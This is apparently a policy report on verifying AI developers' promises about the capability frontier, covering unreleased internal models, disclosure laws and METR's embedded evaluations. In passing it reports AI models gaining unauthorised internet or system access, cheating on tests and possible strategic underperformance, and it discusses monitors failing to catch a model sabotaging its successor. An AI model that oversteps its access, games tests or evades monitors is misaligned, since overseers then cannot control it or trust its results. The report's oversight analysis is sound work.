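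No experiment can prove that a better setup doesn't exist, so the result would be an estimate that later discoveries could overturn. To check it, researchers could take 20 models from the past two years and compare the score its developer reported for each model at release with the best score anyone has since obtained from it on the same tasks. If 18 of the 20 had gained less than 5 points, a 5-point margin would have been enough for 90% of them. The researchers should calculate the margin separately for tests that involve long sequences of actions, because on one such test, ARC-AGI-3, memory settings alone changed scores by 19 points or more.

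## Whether unreleased models count

Even a perfect test can locate the frontier only among the models somebody runs it on. A promise that counts only public models is harder to apply than it sounds. In 2026, leading developers gave different groups access to their models at different times, and a model could lead a public ranking while hardly anyone could use it.

### The stages between internal and public

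| Who can use the model | Example from 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | Anthropic's Model 2 | Only what the company reports |
| Selected partners | Claude Mythos Preview | Partners can test it, others can't |
| Selected users, with independent scores | Gemini 4 Carbon | The scores, though few people can repeat the tests |
| Everyone, with some abilities restricted | Claude Fable 5.1 | The restricted version |

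A promise that applies only on release would not cover models that a company uses internally but never releases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such model, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. Model 2 appeared to be stronger than Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's top model, and the company used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to release.

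Claude Mythos took about four months to reach the public. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account that Anthropic first had models of this class in February but held back general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company gave Mythos Preview to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies on 7 April. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) dates the announcement of Fable 5, a version of the same class, to 9 June. If a rival had released a model in May that was slightly weaker than Mythos but better than anything on general sale, it would have advanced the frontier only if Mythos counted from June rather than from February or April.

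Google's Gemini 4 Carbon raises the same problem with a published score. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at the top of the company's index on 28 October, with 59 points, while only selected users had access. The first users were selected cyber defenders, according to Levytam's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (2026). Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, also started with selected users. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon scored 23 points more than Google's previous model larger than the Flash class, released over seven months earlier. Google's internal models presumably improved throughout those months, while its public models showed only part of that progress.

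Developers also release one model in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations can directly use Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. Mythos also powers a security product available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, who benefit from abilities they can't test. The card states that the model "advances the frontier in coding, knowledge work, and problem-solving". If the 14-day rule had existed in September, that description would have triggered it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a similar split for GPT-6 Astra, releasing the model broadly but at first limiting its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

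A model can also be withdrawn after its release. In June, the White House shut down Anthropic's flagship models (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*). On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked Fable 5 first, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, but noted that Fable 5 was unavailable. If withdrawn models don't count, a release that would have been behind the frontier before a withdrawal could advance it afterwards. It seems better to keep counting them, because rivals already know that their scores are possible.

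A promise that exempts internal use would need to say whether outside contractors count as insiders, because "internal" use can include many of them. 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, reports that a setting meant only for Anthropic's internal use accidentally switched off the filter for dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors. The error lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 133 million exchanges. It doesn't show that the contractors had unreleased models.

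### Mathematical results from unreleased models

Unreleased models can produce results that anyone can check. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used a "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

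These results are better evidence of ability than a company's report of its own benchmark scores, because mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model. But they don't show how far ahead the model is. A public model might have found the same proof if given the same computing power and help from mathematicians. Researchers could test this by giving public models the same problem before anyone publishes the solution. After that, the comparison is unreliable, because a model may have been trained on the proof or found it online.

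### How far ahead internal models are

A gap can mean how long a model stays unreleased, or how much better the best internal model is than the best public one on a given day. Evidence on both is thin, and most of it comes from the companies:

| Models | Estimated gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos class, February to June | About four months from first model to general release | Amodei's account |
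| Model 2 and Mythos 5, summer | About 1.5 points on Anthropic's index | Limited internal test data |
| Best unreleased and best public Claude, November | About three months | Pretraining loss |
| Best unreleased and best public OpenAI model, November | About two months | Pretraining loss |

The four-month figure comes from Amodei's public defence of Anthropic's safety record, where a long delay helped his case. It also describes a class of models rather than one model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) relays an online commentator's figures from Anthropic's index: 158.91 for Mythos Preview, 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 162.79 for Model 2. Customers therefore got a somewhat better model in June than the partners had in April.

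A company's lead can look longer when it is measured from the date the company first had a model instead of the date it released the model. Constantin reports Anthropic's view that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matches Mythos at exploiting software flaws. 吕 dates GLM-5.3's release to 14 August, about two months after the general release of Mythos but six months after Anthropic first had models of that class. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

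How far Model 2 leads Mythos 5 depends heavily on the measure. Its lead on Anthropic's index is 1.5 points. If a point on that index is worth about as much as a point on Epoch's, this is less than six weeks of progress at 14 points a year, and the error is wide enough that the true difference could be close to zero. The lead is larger on CoBench, a set of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. With that many problems, chance would typically shift the difference between two models by about three points, so a lead of 12.5 points is very unlikely to be luck. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%, and Model 2's score is more than a third of the way from Mythos 5's to 85%.

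Mowshowitz suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal tasks, or may have held it back because it was dangerous or would speed up rivals. Specialisation would explain why the model gained so much on CoBench and so little on the general index. In that case, a general index would underestimate the gap in the ability that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

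The losses that Anthropic and OpenAI published allow a rough estimate of how far released models lagged behind unreleased ones in November. Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, has almost the same loss as an unreleased Anthropic model from August, which suggests a lag of about three months. OpenAI's best unreleased model has a loss 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, or a little over two months of progress at the pace Cotra and Denain found for 2026. Both estimates leave out reinforcement learning, so the gap between the finished models' capabilities could be larger or smaller.

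Other evidence is harder to convert into months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex, as writing that having Astra before its general release let the company bring some of its plans forward by six months. That measures the effect on a product schedule, not how far Astra was ahead of public models. Mills cites sources who call the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI "far more powerful" than the public ones. She spoke to more than two dozen people, which makes a substantial gap more credible, but the description includes no score or date.

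Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to grow. When progress speeds up, the same delay produces a larger difference in ability. A four-month lag amounts to 4.7 index points if the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and 9.3 if it rises twice as fast. He also expects the delays to lengthen, because preparing a release takes work that doesn't help internal research, such as building safeguards for customers and training a model to design slides. A company that pays for its chips out of sales still has a strong reason to release good models. But it could sell products built on its best model without offering the model itself, an option that some of Mills's sources favour.

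### The case for counting only public models

Anyone with access to public models can test them, publish the results and challenge a company's claim that its release stayed behind the frontier. Customers also compare public models, so a strong release puts direct pressure on rivals to match it. If a promise is meant to avoid starting races, it makes sense to count the models that rivals and their customers can use.

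Withholding a model doesn't prevent every race, however. A company that sees a rival's unreleased model prove the Riemann hypothesis has a reason to hurry. Companies also announce scores before general release, as Google did with Carbon. A promise meant to avoid races should therefore cover announcements too.

The more serious weakness is that a developer could keep a public-only promise while building a large hidden lead. Suppose the best public model scores 174, and a developer promises never to release anything better. It could train models that score 180, 186 and 192, use each to help build the next, and sell only a model that scores 173. It would then be 18 points ahead of the public frontier, or about 15 months at the recent pace. Anthropic's reported early plan to release only its second-best models would have allowed this.

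### The case for counting internal models

A model can speed up AI research as soon as a company's own researchers have it. Liberty reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. A rule that covered only releases would not slow this work.

Internal models can also cause harm directly. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Mills attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, to unreleased models. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good argument against any promise that applies only once a model is released.

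But if all internal models count, no company knows where the frontier is, and a developer could use a rumour about a rival to excuse its own release. In April, Axios cited one unnamed source in reporting that OpenAI was finalising a model similar to Mythos. If Anthropic had promised not to advance a frontier that included unreleased models, it could have used that report to justify releasing Mythos immediately. The report may well have been right, but nobody outside OpenAI could have checked whether OpenAI's model was slightly stronger or weaker than Mythos.

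Which models count depends on what the promise restricts. If it restricts releases, the developer should compare a new model with models that people outside the company can already use. It shouldn't be able to excuse a release by citing a better model it has kept to itself. If the promise restricts internal research, as the 14-day wait does, the developer should compare the new model with its own best model, released or not, and with rivals' models that have published scores. A rumoured model would count in neither case. Two companies that secretly reach the same level might then both wait, but an unnecessary two-week delay would do little harm.

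This rule would have covered Model 2, as long as it treated an exploratory model in heavy use like any other model. Model 2's small gain on the general index might not have triggered a wait, but its gain on CoBench probably would have. Whether the developer intends to release a model shouldn't matter, since that doesn't affect how much the model helps researchers.

### Patel's proposal to close the gap

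Patel would make it matter less whether unreleased models count by tying internal use to release. He likes Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days, but would also bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had the model for at least 90 days. The public version could have stronger safeguards and even refuse to help with advanced AI research. In his example, Anthropic could have used Mythos in its own AI research only once Fable had also been available to the public.

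He argues that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model has even less reason to let that model build a more capable one. If monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a weapon, they probably can't catch it sabotaging the training of its successor either. He describes the problems a company must solve before releasing a model as a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor.

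That is convincing for the risk that a model escapes control, but less so for misuse. A model that reliably does what its users ask may be fairly safe among vetted employees but very dangerous among millions of strangers, some of whom want to build weapons. Public release therefore requires some safeguards that internal use does not. Patel's rule would also conflict with a promise never to release anything ahead of the public frontier, because a company that wanted to use its best model for research would have to release it first. His rule is meant to reduce secret acceleration and concentrated power, even if the public frontier advances faster as a result.

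### What the law requires companies to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so outsiders generally don't see them.

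SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model when they deploy it. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving a model to selected companies for their own cyber defence would normally count, but using it only inside the developer would not. The requirement covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below that threshold, so a very capable internal model could be too.

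The EU's AI Act relies more on whether a model is on the market. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets or will meet the 10²⁵ threshold. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also report to the Commission's AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards when they bring it to market. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, yet adds that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. It is therefore unclear how far the Act covers a powerful model that its developer never puts on the market but uses for months to help build its successor.

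Neither law makes a company publish how capable its best internal model is or when research with it began. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported compulsory risk assessments for commercially released models, which would have the same limitation. Anthropic voluntarily publishes more than the law requires. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, and describes the review before a model enters internal use. But the report, published on 14 August, covers events only up to 15 July, which thezvi considers a long delay at the current pace. On 5 November, METR, which saw a private version of the report, published its review of the section on automated research. The models it assessed were by then almost four months out of date, about as long as Anthropic had held back Mythos.

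### What disclosure would settle the size of the gap

When companies release a model, they could publish the dates on which its training ended, researchers began using it, the first outside users got access, and it became available to everyone. This would replace Amodei's approximate months with exact dates, and would reveal little about a company's current position because the model would already be public.

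Dates alone would miss models like Model 2. To include them, each company would also have to score its best internal and best public models every quarter, on the same frozen index and with equally good test setups. Each company should also test these models on AI research, because Model 2's lead was much larger there.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points, or four months. A company could likewise report the gap between its best internal and public models in both points and months. Suppose that on 1 January its best public model scores 174 and its best internal model scores 181, and that its internal models first reached 174 the previous 1 October. Its internal frontier is then 7 points, or three months, ahead of its public models.

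Such figures would help competitors, so companies might want to publish them a few months late. But Kaplan has already published the losses of three unreleased models, including one from November, which suggests that Anthropic can tolerate some disclosure of this kind. A year of quarterly figures from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would show whether the gap is growing, as Patel predicts, and whether public scores are close enough to internal ones to use in a promise about AI research.

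## Who could check, and what access they would need

The access a checker needs depends on the claim. Anyone can pay to use the leading public models and compare them. But an outsider can't tell from those models whether a company has trained a better one it hasn't released, or which of its teams have used it.

| Claim | What a checker would need |
|---|---|
| A new release is no better than the best public model | The new model before its release, and rivals' public models |
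| A new model is better than anything its developer had before | The developer's internal models, or reliable scores for them |
| A developer kept a new model out of capabilities research for 14 days | Records of when training ended and which projects used the model |
| A new model is better than every rival's internal model | Access to internal models at every company in the comparison |

An ordinary testing company could check the first claim if the developer handed over its model early. Checking the others would require someone inside the developer, and checking the last would also require someone inside its competitors.

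### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how much an outsider can learn when a company cooperates. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

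METR's list of what it received, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds staffing data and employee surveys. METR also used the dates when most employees gained access to models, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. The dates when each research team gained access would help an evaluator check the 14-day wait.

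Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to run the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores. This reliance is a bigger weakness when checking a promise than when studying a trend, because a company that wants to avoid a wait has a reason to put less effort into testing its new model.

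Most of the METR team, though not all of it, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence alone allows a wide range of answers:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
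| Main analysis of Anthropic's internal index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 could be explained by Anthropic's earlier figures being too low, or by its models being less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

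Access to Anthropic's newer, unreleased models made a lasting change in its pace more plausible. With public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up is much less certain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

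METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so its estimate can't show whether any of Anthropic's models was ahead of OpenAI's or Google's. To find that out, METR would need similar access to at least one rival.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

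Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could accelerate other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, gave the same reason and added that the redacted details had commercial value. He accepted that the redactions left outsiders less able to verify METR's findings. His defense is plausible, and publishing such details could also defeat the purpose of pacing. But as Cotra points out, the redacted parts include METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI, so outsiders have to take an important conclusion on trust.

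Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. Publication would at least have let other experts try. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report, which would give lawmakers the evidence without necessarily giving it to competitors.

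Anthropic also ended one part of the investigation, METR's check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. This is discouraging for proposals to limit how companies use their chips, because enforcing those limits would require this kind of check.

### What outside reviews have caught

METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Similarly, a developer could say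 its model is "not ahead" of its rivals while privately believing there is a 45% chance that it is.

An earlier review by METR (2026) found a simpler mistake in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, where the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

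Preparing for an outside review can also uncover errors. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling material for METR in August found a set of transcripts the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

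METR had much less access for its October review of the same August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's publication review.

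Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

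Reviewers who see only a company's report can find weak arguments in it but can't easily tell whether it omits a model. Outsiders know about Model 2, the strong internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release, because Anthropic chose to describe it. To check the internal frontier, reviewers need access to the company's records of its training runs.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access like an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of such evaluators ongoing access. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise about pacing, and compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

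Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators who are experienced in testing frontier models and independent of the company, which rules out owning its shares.

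The research-speed assessment ended two weeks after this announcement. It shows what a team can do in 11 weeks, but Amodei promised continuing access. An evaluator would need continuing access to see when each training run ends and to notice a breach of the 14-day wait while it is happening.

Critics doubt that anyone working under these conditions can stay independent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He compares Amodei's plan to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also argues that evaluators would depend on Anthropic's investors if those investors paid them, and that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the company.

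METR disclosed that a member of its assessment team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Disclosure lets readers allow for these pressures but doesn't remove them. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after assessing it would help more, but it would make skilled evaluators harder to recruit.

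Other companies have made a looser promise. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, one of the signers, writes that the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could probably meet this pledge by commissioning a short review of its documents, like METR's October review.

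*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that federal legislation may follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the current terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Amodei would go further by including embedded evaluators in the law he proposed in November. Their inclusion would partly answer Karpf's objection.

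### Government testers

Governments can test models themselves, and some developers give them early access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In August 2024, the body now called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before release. Such agreements are voluntary, but since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and fine providers that refuse access.

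Government and private testers also work together. METR (2025) designed its research on capabilities and monitoring to help companies manage risk and governments track it. METR now partners with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

Consent matters less when a developer publishes its model's weights. In September 2025, the US centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so the centre didn't need the company's cooperation.

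A tester can turn such a comparison into a lag by finding when the leading country first had a model with the same score. Suppose a Chinese model released on 1 November scores 162 on an index, and the first American model to reach 162 came out on 1 May. The lag between releases is six months. If the American company had finished training on 1 February and the Chinese company on 1 October, the lag between the finished models would be eight months.

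The estimate is also sensitive to errors in the scores. The frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and at that pace a three-point error shifts the estimated lag by about two and a half months. If the trailing company trained for the published tests, its lag may be longer on new tasks than on published ones.

Estimates of how far other countries lag help show how long a leading country's companies can wait without losing the lead. A 60-to-90-day wait would leave most of an eight-month lead intact but could erase a two-month one. Amodei argues against a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If a government published its lag estimates and methods, others could judge how much waiting that argument rules out.

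### A procedure for checking a claim

Testers have tried parts of a workable check, but mostly for other purposes:

| Step | Closest precedent | What is still untried |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the measure | Epoch AI reuses fixed difficulties and slopes in its indexes for particular fields | Tying a company's promise to a frozen version |
| Name the comparison set | METR's draft policy for trailing developers uses the best models of early 2024 | A dated list that includes internal models |
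| Test before release on unseen tasks | METR tested GPT-5 before release | Running rivals' models on the same tasks with equal budgets |
| Publish a verdict | METR published its conclusions about Anthropic | A verdict on whether a model leads |
| Settle disputes | ARC Prize and OpenAI argued publicly about test settings | A binding rule agreed in advance |

The tester would first set the tasks, the scoring rules and the margin. It could keep the tasks secret but publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that would change if anyone edited them. When it released the tasks, anyone could confirm that they hadn't changed.

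The promise would then list the models in the comparison on a given date. For the 14-day wait, the list should include the developer's own best internal model and rivals' models with published scores. The tester should also have the right to check the developer's training records for models missing from the list.

Next, the tester would run each model on the secret tasks at several budgets, keeping each budget the same for every model and using the settings its developer recommends. If the promise is about releases, the tester can do this shortly before release. If the promise is to wait for a period that starts after training, the tester needs the model on the first day of that period.

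METR's work on GPT-5 suggests some further safeguards for this step. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming and also revealed many cases of cheating (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. METR expected this approach to need considerable further work to stay useful as models improved.

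The verdict should give the probability that the new model is ahead, and the promise must state in advance whether the company waits if the result is too close to call. Probabilities discourage oversimplified reporting. The opening summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave METR's finding as a pace around twice that of a year earlier and omitted the range.

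Finally, the developer or a rival would have, say, three days to request one rerun, and would have to say which setting it thought was wrong. A second tester would do the rerun, and its result would be final for that model. The wait would continue in the meantime, so the developer couldn't shorten it by objecting. If the first tests took seven days, the objection period three and the rerun four, the whole process would just fit into 14 days. METR's time-horizon tests are too slow for that schedule, so the tester would need faster ones.

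### Secrecy, consent and cost

Competitors won't willingly show each other their unreleased models, but they might show them to the same evaluator. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has tested the systems that monitor internal AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator with teams inside two companies could run the same secret tasks at both and report only which model was ahead. The trailing company would learn that it was behind, but nothing about how its rival got ahead.

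An evaluator with several companies' secrets would also attract thieves. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Keeping the models and detailed results on each developer's own systems would reduce the risk, because the evaluator would keep only the verdict.

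Secret verdicts would also leave outside experts relying on judgement they can't inspect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that experts can't develop safety standards that way. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Her objection applies less to claims about the frontier, since testers already have tolerable methods for ranking models. But outsiders could improve those methods only if evaluators published the tasks and scores, perhaps six months after the verdict.

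Outside checkers' dependence on the company's consent is harder to fix. At Anthropic, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but the company controlled what METR could see and publish. A voluntary promise could limit that control by requiring the company to disclose every request it refused and every check it ended early. METR's right to reveal redactions shows that companies will accept some such terms. But a company could still end the arrangement, so a promise that is expensive to keep probably needs a law to enforce it.

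Cost is a smaller obstacle. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, so repeating it every quarter at six companies would occupy roughly 14 people full time. Even if each person cost $400,000 a year, about what Karpf says Anthropic offers entry-level staff, the total would be under $6 million a year. Running four models three times each to compare them, at the roughly $20,000 per run that ARC Prize spent on some of its tests, would add about $240,000 per release. Large AI companies can easily afford this, but it may be difficult to find people who have the right skills and no ties to the companies.

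### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules for handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

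The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what information the researchers shared and what permission they had. A company needs rules for sensitive material, and a researcher could break them with good intentions. But if employees believe talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will say less, whatever the true reason for these dismissals. The evaluator would then depend more on the records managers choose to provide.

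An agreement with an embedded evaluator should specify in writing what employees may tell the evaluator, through which channels, and who decides in unclear cases. The agreement should also protect anyone who follows those rules in good faith, and let the evaluator report suspected reprisals without the company's approval.

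## Whether earlier promises about the frontier were kept

Even with full access to a company, an evaluator can't check a promise that is too vague. Since 2023, campaigners, companies and the US government have used the frontier to define which models a rule should cover, usually without saying how to determine where the frontier is. Some of the best-known assurances were never written down, and the evidence for them is people's memories of private conversations.

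### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It asked every AI lab to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and to make the pause "public and verifiable". If the labs didn't agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

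One advantage of naming GPT-4 rather than "the frontier" was that the reference point would not move if another company pulled ahead. But the letter contained no measure of power, and because it restricted training, a lab would have had to predict how powerful a model would be before training it.

The organisers answered this objection nine days later in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023). They wrote that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, and that a pause could apply above some threshold, but they gave no number. Elsewhere on the page they described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4". This is a different test, because a smaller model trained on more data can be more capable. OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so other labs would have had to guess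 both.

A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that AI companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. They broke no promise by continuing, because the letter was a request. A better measure probably would not have changed the outcome either, since an exact compute limit would not have persuaded a company that didn't want to stop.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that pausing "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well, an objection unrelated to measurement. He said the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

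### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed with the White House on eight commitments, which included having insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protecting unreleased model weights and reporting what new models could do. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

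The document lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of released models that a new model would have to beat to advance the frontier. It doesn't specify how to test this, how much better the new model must be, or who decides. The companies promised to take extra care when they advanced the frontier, but they did not promise to stop advancing it.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a think tank, pointed out that this scope left out any new system that was only as capable as GPT-4. A company that had just caught up could have released its model without outside testing and still kept its promise. "Current" was also ambiguous. If it meant current at signing, the threshold stayed at the level of July 2023, which nearly every leading model since then has exceeded. If it meant current at each release, the threshold rose with the frontier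 and the commitments covered far fewer models.

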